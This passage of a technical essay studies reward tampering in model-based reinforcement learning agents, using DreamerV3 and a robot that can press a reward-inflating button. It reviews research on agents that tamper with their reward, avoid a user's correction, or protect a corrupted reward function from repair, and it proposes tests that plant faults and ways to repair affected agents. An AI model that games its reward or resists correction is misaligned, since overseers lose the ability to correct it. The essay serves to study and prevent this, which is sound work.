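E[R(Sₜ₊₁; θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₜ) | sₜ, π]

The robot might know of a switch that would replace its reward function with one that always returns 5. If it is a standard agent, it counts those future 5s and heads for the switch. The other agent evaluates the same future with its current reward function, which gives 0 for standing next to a switch, so it keeps working.

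If the reward function changes, the agent's later actions may undo its earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can plan. An agent that considers this inconsistency expects its later actions to follow the changed function, so it has a reason to keep the function as it is. An agent that ignores the inconsistency plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to change or protect that function.

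In one gridworld example, the designers want the agent to gather diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and stepping on certain tiles switches what the function rewards. The standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. The agent that considers how a changed reward function would alter its later behavior avoids the user and the tiles and keeps gathering rocks. The agent that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user, so its reward function is corrected and it gathers diamonds.

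The result for agents that ignore the inconsistency depends on the assumptions that the reward function does not affect the environment directly and that it scores states without regard to its own future parameters. The result also doesn't cover an agent that feeds its reward function false inputs, like the car with the GPS bug. For those cases, Everitt and colleagues propose computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, or from its whole history.

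DreamerV3 already resembles an agent that ignores the inconsistency. In every rollout the reward head scores imagined states with its present weights, and no rollout anticipates how training will change them. The protection this offers depends on where the present function came from:

- If the designers wrote the reward function and it correctly gives 0 at the button, the plan of walking there and holding the button scores 0. The robot stays at work, which scores 10.
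- If a developer froze the reward head before the accident and it predicts 0 at the button, the result is the same.
- If the reward head has trained on the tampered readings, the present function itself gives 5 at the button, and the plan scores 452.

The theorem still holds in the last case. The robot has no incentive to change its reward function, and goes to the button because the function already assigns that state a high reward. The accident and the training that followed changed the function. The theorem is about the agent's incentives, so it doesn't rule out such a change.

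Everitt and colleagues write that the choice between an agent that considers the inconsistency and one that ignores it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Here, an agent that considers the inconsistency would avoid the button only if it could foresee what pressing it would do to the reward head, which the robot doesn't know before its first visit. After the accident, it would have a reason to protect the corrupted head from repair. An agent that ignores the inconsistency would do nothing to prevent the accident, but it wouldn't resist the repair.

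In DreamerV3, roughly 23% of the inflation still reaches the critic through recorded rewards even when the reward head is clean. For one five-step press, that is about 5 points, more than the roughly 2 points the robot loses by detouring to the button and back. A developer who wants the protection of current-reward-function optimization therefore also has to keep tampered rewards out of the critic's targets.

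### Reward learning that the agent can influence

The weak point is that the robot's actions affect what its reward head learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), give precise definitions for this problem. They treat reward learning as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history h of actions and observations. The rule is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn does not depend on its policy π. In symbols, with e(h) for the average reward function learned from history h,

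Σₕ P(h | π) e(h)

has the same value for every policy.

A stricter condition is that the rule be *uninfluenceable*. The right reward function then depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, and the history serves only as evidence about that:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over possible environments μ

The main example is a child who will adopt the career recommended by the first parent it asks. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the learning is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor," it can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the learning is riggable.

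Unriggable learning can still lead an agent to manipulate its reward. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that color. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the colors. Each reward function keeps a probability of one half, so the learning is unriggable. The agent nevertheless makes the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

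A reward head that trains on observed reward is riggable by this definition. The head typically ends up predicting little or no reward at the button if the robot stays away from it, and a reward of 5 if the robot presses it. Armstrong and colleagues study agents that foresee what they will learn and act accordingly. In the worst case, such an agent steers its learning even though doing so guarantees a loss under every reward function it might learn. DreamerV3 cannot deliberately steer its learning, because its rollouts leave out future changes to the head, but random exploration can have the same effect on what the head learns.

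One remedy is the counterfactual approach, in which the agent optimizes the reward function it would have learned had it followed a fixed, safe policy. For example, a safe policy that never leaves the sink would never teach the robot that pressing the button gives a reward of 5. This approach is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate what would have happened under the safe policy, and that policy has to visit enough places for the reward predictor to learn anything useful.

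The other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, treats recorded rewards as evidence about an intended reward function that the agent never sees. An agent that knew a source was untrustworthy would not learn from it. The designer must specify in advance how likely each reading is when the channel works and when it doesn't, because no data can reveal the intended reward directly. Using DreamerV3's loss is equivalent to assuming every recorded reward is correct, so a reading of 5 can never count as evidence of a fault.

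Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, the designers must settle a great deal beforehand, even what counts as "asking" and "a parent" in the career example.

### The argument that agents do not seek reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people expect too much reward-seeking from trained agents. In his view, reward mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent that receives reward for putting trash away gets better at noticing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. If the agent has never pressed the button that delivers the reward, training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. By the time the agent understands the button, it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into an agent that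 neglects trash, so it declines.

Turner compares this to a person who knows that a drug would be intensely pleasant but doesn't cross the world to try it. Proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the highest possible reward assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which real agents don't do.

If the agent has never reached the tampered state, its reward head has no readings from the button that would train it to predict a high reward there. The plan of holding the button therefore scores close to 0, as in the calculation above. The size of the available reward doesn't affect this score until the robot records that reward.

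Turner acknowledges that his argument supports the opposite conclusion once exploration reaches the button. If an agent presses the button early in training, learning makes it more likely to press again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do.

Waiting probably would not protect an agent like the robot. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns its policy directly from rewards. He expects similar conclusions for model-based agents, but thinks much depends on how heavily they rely on search at runtime. DreamerV3 scores rollouts only by predicted reward and estimated value. The score includes no penalty for a state's effect on the agent's later preferences, so a better understanding of the button makes the route to it easier to plan without making the button less attractive.

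Turner seems to accept part of this. A commenter on his essay imagined a gridworld in which distant buttons determine the reward, and predicted that a sizable fraction of model-based agents would learn to manipulate the buttons, even if wrong settings were heavily penalized. Turner replied that he would predict roughly the same, and that his point was about agents that don't come across the button early on.

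Byrnes is more confident about how quickly the habit would form. In *Reward button alignment* (2025) he argues that a few presses would make a brain-like AI want more, just as one good meal can send a person back to a restaurant by an unfamiliar bus route. This is an analogy about systems that do not exist yet. DreamerV3 learns through many small updates, so it may need to replay its five readings dozens of times for the same effect. His conditions for the habit to form apply better here than his estimate of speed. They are that the agent already understands its surroundings, the press is a conspicuous event just before the reward, and competing rewards are small. The robot meets all three if its world model covers the route, the pressed button looks distinctive and the reward for its work is only 0.1 per step.

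### When no amplification follows

An accident at the button does not lead to a habit if any of the following conditions holds for the rest of training:

- **The prediction stays below the threshold.** This can happen because the head has had too few replays, or because it averages the false readings with many ordinary ones from similar places.
- **The fault rarely recurs.** At a discount of 0.99, a button that inflates fewer than about one reading in 46 is worth less than the robot's work once the head has learned the average.
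- **The work pays nearly as much as the fault.** If the reward channel cannot report more than 1 and the work earns 0.95 per step, a button ten steps away is not worth the walk at a discount of 0.99. A small gap can still matter when the fault is close by, as it did for the Q-learning agent on the grid.
- **The button is too far away, or the episode ends too soon.** The formulas above give the limits for a particular agent.
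- **The policy never finds the route in imagination.** The world model may predict the surroundings of the button too poorly, or the buffer may discard the event before the critic's estimates have spread. This protection is temporary, because DreamerV3's policy always keeps 1% of its probability spread evenly over all actions, and further accidents remain possible.
- **Recorded rewards no longer influence the agent.** The reward head has to be frozen in a clean state, and the critic must not train on recorded rewards either.

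The last condition has an exception for agents that receive their past rewards as input. A participant in the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network with memory that is trained to choose between two levers. Only one lever gives reward at a time, and the rewarding lever changes from time to time. After training, the network's weights stay fixed. When the rewarding lever changes again, the network tries the old one a few times, receives nothing and switches. Such an agent could press the robot's button, register the high reading and keep pressing for the rest of the episode without any update to its reward head or critic.

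## Testing an agent by giving it something to stumble on

Whether an accident becomes a habit depends partly on factors that a developer can only estimate from the agent's settings, such as whether the reward head can distinguish a pressed button from a bare wall. In a simulator, the developer can test for the habit directly by adding a harmless fault that raises the recorded reward, letting the agent train until it runs into the fault, and watching what it does afterwards.

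### Planting the fault

The fault should be hard to trigger by random exploration, so that the agent has a clean period before the first tampering event. In the gridworlds that Opryshko and colleagues used, undirected exploration found the faults quickly, so they had to collect clean data in copies of the environments without the faults. They didn't need such copies for their simulated robots, because those faults required an arm to hold still or a body to move fast, which random motion rarely achieves.

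A developer can estimate the accident rate by running a random policy first. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per step, a run of N steps has none with probability

e^(−λN)

At three accidents per million steps, about 5% of million-step runs would have no accident, and the first would come after about 330,000 steps on average. Some faults, like the one in Reacher, are easier for an agent to reach when it is good at its task. Testing only a random policy would underestimate the rate of these accidents, so the developer should also test a trained agent.

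The fault must also produce a large enough false reward to make returning worthwhile. If the robot gets a reward of 0.1 per step at work, a single false reading of 2 from a button ten steps away falls just short of the threshold calculated earlier. The robot would have no reason to return even if its head predicted the reading perfectly, so the test would give false reassurance about larger faults.

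*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) describes a convenient way to build such a test. A layer of software around an existing environment adds the exploit, and a function returns 1 whenever an action triggers it and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to read through the agent's behavior to count tampering events. The agent acts only through this layer and never sees the function's output. The paper's environments are text games for language models, with exploits such as a hidden file that contains the answer, but the same design suits a robot and a button.

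The developer can instead script the accident by taking control of the robot, driving it to the button, holding the button for five steps and handing control back. The event then has the same size and timing in every run, but the robot's own policy might never have taken that route. Opryshko and colleagues suggest an even easier check for tuning their method. The developer adds an artificial transition that changes the best policy and counts the training steps until the agent learns the new policy.

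### What to record

The experimenter must log the intended reward without giving it to the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) established this practice by giving each environment a reward function for the agent and a separate performance function that the agent never observes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly advises developers in practical work to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

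At the first event, the wrapper's flag can pause training before the false reading reaches a batch. The developer then records the step number and saves a copy of the whole agent, including its replay buffer. From that point on, the log should follow three quantities:

- **The visit rate.** This is the share of steps that the agent spends in the tampered state, compared with the share for a random policy. Counts per episode can mislead. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, labeled an agent a heavy tamperer if it pressed a reset action more than five times per episode. All 80 runs with the action met this criterion, but a random policy would press about 91 times in a 640-step episode.
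- **The head's prediction at the tampered state.** The developer can keep the recorded sequence that leads to the button and pass it through the world model every few thousand steps.
- **Task performance.** This is the intended reward per episode.

The reward head's prediction helps explain why an agent stays away from the button. Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward head often misses rare rewards. An agent that stays away for this reason may start returning once a developer raises the replay ratio or smooths the rewards. The prediction can also give early warning of a change in behavior. Opryshko and colleagues observed that the policy changed only after the critic had begun to assign the new behavior a higher value, and by then the reward model also predicted more reward for it.

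Another useful test is to compare the return the agent predicts with the return it gets. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this for a planning agent that swings up a two-link pendulum, using ten test episodes from each of three runs with different random seeds. The differences were small, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting errors in its model.

A small difference between the predicted and observed returns is less reassuring after a tampering event, because the reward predictor may have learned the false readings accurately. The comparison therefore has to include the intended return. If the predicted return is higher than the observed one, the model has made an ordinary error. If the two agree but both are higher than the intended return, the agent has probably learned to expect the tampered reward.

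### Runs to compare

Frequent visits after a first event do not prove the event caused them. Roth and colleagues had three language models play the word game Wordle ten times in a row with the earlier games still in memory. They repeated this 20 times per model. Once a model had exploited the hidden answer file, it almost always did so again. The models' weights did not change between games, so any effect of the first exploit came through the remembered text. Some of the pattern may also be selection, since a model prone to exploiting the file in one game is likely to be prone to it in the next.

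To separate cause from selection, the developer can continue training from the saved copy in several ways:

| Run | What changes | What a comparison with the unprotected run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Nothing | – |
| Event deleted | The buffer drops the inflated steps before training uses them | The effect of learning from the event |
| Head frozen | The reward head stops updating before the event | The contribution of the head |
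| Head frozen, critic shielded | The critic also stops using recorded rewards | The joint contribution of the head and critic |
| Intended reward | The agent records the intended reward at every step | The cost to the task |

If the developer deletes only the first event, the comparison measures the effect of that event alone, because later accidents can still start the habit. Measuring the combined effect requires deleting every inflated step. DreamerV3's critic trains partly on recorded rewards, so the developer needs one run with only the reward head frozen and another that also shields the critic from those rewards. If the robot still goes back to the button in the first run but stops in the second, the critic was responsible.

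The comparisons need many runs. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer found that runs with the same seed could differ between processor types, so comparing groups of runs is safer than comparing matched pairs. If none of 20 runs develops a habit, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still reaches 17%. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take about 72 runs, all without a habit.

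### Seven environments with planted faults

The best existing tests of this kind come from Opryshko and colleagues, who built them to evaluate their method of screening new transitions. Each environment tracks the intended reward separately from the observed reward:

| Environment | Intended task | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upward by stepping on arrows | A cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5, but collecting it repeatedly moves the box down |
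| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The penalty for crossing depends on a supervisor who is present only half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes that keep drying out | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area | A switch changes the recorded reward for rocks from −1 to 10 per step |
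| Reacher | Move an arm's tip to a target | Holding the tip in a small fixed region for 15 steps gives 50 once |
| Ant | Walk forward on four legs | High speed combined with contact forces above 400 adds ten times the force |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | High speed with the front tip close to the ground adds 1 per millimeter of the tip's negative height |

The faults in Ant and HalfCheetah imitate real sensor failures. Hard footfalls can saturate a walking robot's accelerometers, and an optical speed sensor can overestimate speed when it is too close to the ground.

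In Absent Supervisor, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* along with Tomato Watering, the agent exploits a gap in supervision but does not interfere with the reward channel, so this is not strictly tampering. The environment still shows how an agent can settle on an exploit too early. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning locked into the shortcut before they had discovered the safe route.

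For comparison, Opryshko and colleagues trained unprotected learners with ten seeds per environment. The learners used DDQN, which learns a value for each action, in the four gridworlds and TD3 in the three robot environments. In all seven environments, they found and pursued the false rewards. Their observed returns rose sharply while their performance on the intended task collapsed.

The Reacher result most closely resembles the accidents that concern designers of exploring agents, because the tampered state is hard to reach by chance. The arm's intended reward is the negative of its distance from the target, minus a penalty for effort, so it can never be above zero, and even perfect performance at the task earns less than one bonus of 50. The arm first moved at random for 30,000 steps, or 600 episodes. After a target inside the region led TD3 to the bonus, it prioritized the bonus over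 reaching targets.

Two comparisons provide good evidence that learning from the bonus caused this change. Agents whose screening method discarded the inflated transitions performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward, and so did agents with a frozen reward model. These runs correspond to the deletion and frozen-head runs in the protocol. However, the experiment does not show whether a single bonus would have been enough to cause the change, because agents in the unprotected arm could collect more as they trained.

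In Ant, the unprotected learner walked worse than the one trained on the intended reward. Under the stated formula, one step that triggers the fault adds at least 4,000 to the observed reward. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing steps with high contact forces does not lead to a stable gait. An agent could therefore lose its original skill because of an accident without becoming good at repeating the accident.

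One version of Box Moving serves as a control by placing the reward of 5 at the top, where collecting it does not stop the agent from moving the box upward. Returning to this cell is harmless, so a safeguard that prevents it is too strict. Developers can add a similar harmless bonus to their own tests.

### When tampering pays less than the task

In those environments, exploits can yield more reward than doing the task as intended, so a learner that pursues them is doing what its observed reward favors. Metoyer tested a case in which solving the task yields more reward than any amount of tampering without solving it.

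The main task was DoorKey, a small gridworld where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It receives close to 1 for a quick solution and nothing for a failure. Because such a rare reward is hard to learn from, Metoyer added a second reward based on three simulated needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The matching event lowers it. The total drive is the sum of the squared needs,

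D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the added reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. If the drive rises, the reward is negative.

In some runs, the agent also had an action that set all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this action tampers with the inputs to the reward function. Taking it at the start of an episode gives a reward equal to the whole initial drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

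Pressing it repeatedly cannot pay more than that in total. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ ≤ 0.75

Here the final t stands for step T. The needs have to grow again before another press can give any reward, and their growth loses exactly as much reward as the press then gives back. The cap still holds with discounting, because the loss comes before the gain and so counts for slightly more.

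An episode that does not reach the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. To find out what solving the task could earn, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts, then tried adding one or two uses of the reset action along the way. At the need-growth rates used in the tampering runs, the best of these routes earned at least 1.46 after discounting on every layout. The best policy therefore still goes to the goal, though it may use the reset action once or twice on the way.

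PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, did not learn this policy. With the reset action, it solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 runs with the same seeds but without the action. In KeyCorridor, a similar task that ends with picking up a ball, it solved 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

This is a failure of learning, because the reward favored solving the task. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 agents with the reset action reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first made real progress in learning to reach it, and most had found it by chance and never learned from it.

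The trained policies remained close to random. When replayed, they collected 93–96% of the capped reward, but less than half of what the best solutions earned in total. Depending on the setting, they pressed the reset action on 6% to 27% of steps near the end of training, compared with 14% for a random policy. A developer who looked only at the visit rate could therefore miss the damage to the task.

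Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. A random policy already presses often enough to collect most of the capped reward. PPO also rescales its learning signal within each batch, so the frequent rewards from presses may outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. DreamerV3's return normalization could have a similar effect.

Penalizing the agent for each press restored its performance on the task. In one setting, PPO solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Developers can use this fix only if they already know which action tampers with the reward.

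*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* tested whether an automatic search could find a more robust reward. The search tried different settings for four simulated needs and kept those that helped PPO learn, in environments without a working reset action. Before the search began, Metoyer publicly registered a plan to add the action afterwards and to predict that learning would collapse if using it at the start of an episode earned a positive reward. Under the reward that the search selected, using the action at the start did earn a positive reward, and learning collapsed. PPO solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 4 of 20 with it, and the average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. Metoyer recommends that when developers select a reward, they use environments that include any exploits they can anticipate.

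The agent can take the reset action at every step in these experiments, so they don't reproduce a rare accident. They are better evidence that an opportunity to tamper can prevent learning than that one chance event can start a habit.

### The missing test on a planning agent

These experiments show that training can reinforce an exploit once an agent has found it. But DDQN and PPO, like TD3, are model-free, so the experiments don't show what planning in imagined rollouts would add.

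There appears to be no published experiment that plants a rare tampering opportunity for a planning agent with a learned reward head and follows it after the first event. This includes agents of the Dreamer and TD-MPC types, as well as those like MuZero, which uses a learned model to search through possible sequences of actions. The closest work leaves out an essential part:

- *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, has a gridworld with a tile that lets a planning agent set its reward to the maximum. It illustrates the incentive to tamper, but not how a neural reward head learns from an accident.
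- Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, reports that DreamerV3's imagined rewards reached about 50 times its recorded rewards in a maze where rewards were rare. The maze had no planted fault, so this gap reflects errors in the model. It is a preprint by an independent researcher and needs replication, but it is a reason to include a run without a button in any test of DreamerV3.

The missing experiment can use the robot example. DreamerV3 would train for a million steps at a replay ratio of 32, with the same rewards and the same ten-step walk to the button. At step 100,000, the developer would drive the robot to the button, hold it for five steps and then start the comparison runs from the saved copy. Twenty seeds per condition would be enough to detect a large effect.

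To measure how much planning contributes, the developer would need one more run. The reward head and critic would still train on the recorded data, but the developer would set the reward to zero whenever an imagined rollout reached the pressed button. A small classifier, trained on model states with the wrapper's flags as labels, could recognize these imagined visits. Comparing this run with the unprotected one would show how much the false rewards in imagined rollouts add to the habit.

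The period between the first and second real visits matters most, because the buffer receives no new inflated readings and the robot can learn about the button only from the original five steps. At regular intervals, the developer can start a copy of the robot ten steps from the button and count how often it goes there, without storing these test episodes in the buffer. If the earlier calculations are right, the robot should begin to return some time after the head's prediction passes about 0.1 per step. If the prediction stays well above that level and the robot still does not return, the problem is in the planning or the policy. If the robot returns while the prediction is still close to zero, the critic is the likelier cause.

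Further runs could vary one setting at a time. A replay ratio of 512 would test whether more training on the same event speeds up the habit, and a button that looks like bare wall would test whether the head has to recognize the tampered state. Another run could disable the button after the first five readings to test whether the habit then fades as expected.

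## Choosing what the replay buffer keeps and repeats

How much a tampering event affects training depends on how often the agent replays it. Under uniform sampling, the agent replays the event in proportion to its share of the buffer. Many agents instead favor steps that are new, surprising or highly rewarded, and a tampering event is often all three.

### One event among a million steps

Suppose the robot has held the button down for 15 steps and its buffer contains one million steps. With batches of 1,024 steps and uniform sampling, the expected number of tampered steps in a batch is

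1,024 × 15 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.015

If the sampler gives each tampered step a hundred times the weight of an ordinary one, the number becomes

1,024 × 1,500 / (999,985 + 1,500) ≈ 1.5

DreamerV3 replays sequences of 64 steps, so the tampered steps come in groups of about 12. In the table, the same weights apply to whole sequences, and the assumed replay ratio of 32 gives 3,125 updates per 100,000 new steps.

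| | Uniform | Hundredfold priority |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered steps per batch | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| Batches that contain any | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8 |
| Tampered steps replayed over 100,000 new steps | 48 | about 4,800 |

Priority also changes what the policy practices, because more imagined rollouts then begin at the button or on the way to it.

Hafner and colleagues found that prioritized replay improved DreamerV3, but kept uniform sampling because it was easier to implement. Developers therefore have a reason to use prioritized replay. Even without it, the queue of new sequences brings a new event into training almost immediately, regardless of buffer size. A developer who wants to check readings before the agent trains on them has to hold new sequences back until the check has run.

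### Priority by prediction error

The usual form of prioritized replay ranks steps by temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's estimate for a state and what the next step suggests it should have been:

δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x)

The priority of a step is (|δ| + ε)^α, where δ is the critic's error on that step, ε is a small constant, and α sets how strongly the sampler favors large errors. Before the critic has learned about the button, a reading of 5 there produces an error of about 4.9. If ordinary steps have errors of 0.05, the tampered steps get about 22 times the weight of ordinary ones with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.7. Once the critic has learned the false reward, the error and the extra weight disappear. Prioritizing by error therefore speeds up the learning of a false reward but doesn't keep the event in training indefinitely.

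The extra weight lasts longer if the head cannot distinguish the pressed button from a bare wall. In the earlier example, 5 false readings among 1,000 steps raised the prediction to 0.025. If the sampler ranks steps by the reward head's error, with the same constants, the false readings remain the worst-predicted steps and the prediction settles at about 0.21, which is above the 0.11 at which returning to a button ten steps away becomes worthwhile. Some versions of prioritized replay prevent this shift by reducing the loss on each step in proportion to how much they oversample it.

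Curious Replay combines prediction error with novelty. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, give step i the priority

pᵢ = cβ^(vᵢ) + (|Lᵢ| + ε)^α

where vᵢ counts how often the agent has replayed the step and Lᵢ is the world model's loss on it. They set c to 10,000, β and α to 0.7, and ε to 0.01. New steps enter with a priority of 100,000, and the sampler updates a step's priority only after training on it.

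Kauvar and colleagues did not test corrupted rewards, so we have to infer the effect on a tampering event from the formula. At first the event gets no more weight than any other new experience, because the count term dominates. That term falls from 10,000 after the first replay to about 11 after the twentieth. The agent would therefore probably replay the event about twenty times soon after the accident, instead of spreading those replays over the rest of the run.

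After that, the priority depends on the loss term, which sums the errors in predicting the image, the reward and the next model state. A false reward may therefore raise the priority very little. If the loss on ordinary steps is 50 and the false reward adds 7, the priority rises by only about 10%. A button that lights up or moves in an unfamiliar way would also raise the image loss, and the agent would replay the event more often until it had learned to predict it.

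Two of their experiments support the idea that Curious Replay favors such events. In one, a ball appeared in an arena that the agent had explored for 500,000 steps. The agent began interacting with the ball more than six times sooner with Curious Replay than without it. In the other, Curious Replay raised DreamerV3's score on Crafter from 14.5% to 19.4%, and it replayed steps involving newly discovered resources more often than uniform sampling would. A pressed button that gives a reward of 5 would look much like a newly discovered resource. Kauvar and colleagues note that they did not design the method for settings where the reward function changes.

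### Priority by return

DreamerV3-XP gives a trajectory a score based on its total return R, the critic's error δ and the error ε in reconstructing the agent's inputs. Bierling and colleagues define the score as

s = (λᵣ + λ_δ δ)R + λ_ε ε

where the λ terms are fixed weights. They tested the agent on five tasks, mostly with two random seeds, and none of the tasks had a corrupted reward. The formula nevertheless suggests that return is a more dangerous basis for priority than error.

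A 64-step sequence of ordinary work has a return of 6.4. If the robot spends 20 of those steps walking to the button and back and 15 holding it, the return is about 78. If the agent samples in proportion to the score, the return term alone would make it replay the tampered sequence about 12 times as often as an ordinary one. The score multiplies the return by the critic's error, so the first tampering event would get still more weight.

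As the critic learns, its error falls but the return stays high, so the event keeps most of its priority even after the agent has fully learned the false reward. If the robot then spends whole sequences at the button, those sequences have returns of 320, or 50 times the ordinary return. The sampler would therefore replay this behavior more often as the habit grew.

DreamerV3-XP also gives the agent an extra reward that could draw the robot back to the button sooner. This reward is the average reward that several world models predict, plus the variance of their predictions. If half of the models predict a successful press worth 5 and the other half predict a miss worth 0, the average is 2.5 and the variance is 6.25. The total is 8.75, which is more than the false reward. The agent mixes this with the ordinary reward, so the full amount doesn't reach the policy, but uncertainty about the button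 still makes it more attractive.

### What old data can and cannot correct

Replaying old clean data keeps the reward head accurate in ordinary states. If the robot trained only on its latest experience, it could forget how much reward its work earns, and the button would look better by comparison. But old data can contradict a false reward only if they include clean readings from the same state, so even a million steps at the sink provide no evidence about the state where the button is pressed.

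Even where clean readings exist, it takes many of them: by the earlier calculation, about 660 zeros to offset 15 readings of 5.

A first-in-first-out buffer eventually discards the event, but this removes all the tampered data only if the robot has not returned to the button before then. A smaller buffer discards the event sooner but samples it more often while it remains. In a buffer of 10,000 steps, the 15 tampered steps are sampled as often as they would be if they had a hundred times the normal priority in a buffer of a million steps, but they stay for only 10,000 steps. If the robot learns to return to the button in that time, new inflated readings replace the old ones. From then on, the tampered share of the buffer equals the share of time the robot spends at the button, whatever the buffer's size.

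The closest experiments concern genuine rewards that change. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, in a simulated arm task with two rewarding targets. The first target gave a reward of 4 and the second gave 2. The experimenters then cut the first reward to 1 and let the agent train only near that target. With a large first-in-first-out buffer, the agent still predicted about 2.5 there at the end of training, because the buffer contained many old readings. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 but forgot the reward at the other target.

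Emptying the buffer causes the same forgetting. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), the experimenters cleared the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with episodes from a random policy. The agent then lost its reward predictions for places it no longer visited. A developer who discovers a fault should therefore not just wipe the buffer.

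Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose removing old data only near the agent's latest experience. Their buffer uses a learned measure of distance between states. When a neighborhood is full, a new step replaces the oldest one there. With this buffer, DreamerV2 learned the new reward of about 1 and remembered the other target.

For the robot, this rule would work well after a technician disconnects the button, because new zeros would quickly displace the old 5s. It could do harm while the button still works, because new 5s would displace any clean readings from the same place. If the robot never went back, the old 5s would stay in the buffer indefinitely. They could also be sampled more often, because the rule leaves a much smaller buffer. In one task it kept about 30,000 steps, while the ordinary buffer kept 4.5 million. If all 15 tampered steps survived, each batch would contain about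 0.5 of them on average instead of 0.003.

### Repairing the agent after discovery

Suppose the robot presses the button at step 100,000 of a million-step run, and a technician finds and repairs the fault at step 500,000. Deleting the 15 transitions prevents the agent from training on them again, but under uniform sampling it has already trained on each about 52 times. The reward head still predicts a high reward at the button, and the buffer no longer contains any reading from there to correct it. Imagined rollouts keep using that prediction, so the critic and policy can keep learning from the false reward.

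Deletion can also damage the world model. If the buffer joins the steps before and after the deleted ones, the model learns that the robot can jump from one to the other. DreamerV3 also stores a model state with each step, and the states recorded just after the press may still contain information about it until replay refreshes them.

Masking outdated rewards avoids the gap. In their DreamerV2 experiments, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues blanked out these rewards and ignored the reward loss on those steps, but still trained on the rest of the trajectory. This worked because the agent was collecting new, correct rewards in the same place. Without new, correct rewards from the button, nothing would lower the reward the robot predicts there.

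To correct the prediction directly, the developer can relabel each 5 with the intended reward of 0. Every later replay then lowers the prediction, and the correction also reaches the critic. Each relabelled step gets only about 22 more replays before the run ends, less than half as many as trained the head on the false reward, so it makes sense to raise the priority of these steps for a while. The developer has to know the intended reward and, if the fault remains, relabel every new visit too.

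Continued training on clean data helps only if the data include examples of the pressed button. After the repair, the robot collects such examples when it returns to the button, and the training works much faster if the developer has already deleted the 5s.

Rolling back to a checkpoint is the most thorough remedy. The developer restores the networks, the optimizer and the buffer to their state before the first event, then resumes training. This removes everything the agent learned from the event, as long as no earlier event went unnoticed. In the example, the rollback discards 400,000 steps of experience. The developer can reuse the clean part of the later log, but the changed policy collected it and may have spent too much time near the button.

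A compromise that needs less compute would be to reset the reward head, critic and policy, then retrain them on the relabelled buffer. The rest of the world model, which learns little from rewards, could stay. A fresh reward head predicts zero everywhere, so the false prediction disappears immediately. No published work appears to have tested this approach, or relabelling and rollback, on a model-based agent that has learned a tampered reward.

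### Unlearning and data attribution

Developers can judge such repairs by the standard of exact unlearning. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, call unlearning exact if the repaired learner has the same probability distribution as one that received a harmless dummy episode in place of the deleted one. The standard also covers later behavior, so a robot that still visits the button because of the deleted event does not meet it. A developer can check for this by comparing the repaired robot's behavior with the event-deleted test runs described earlier.

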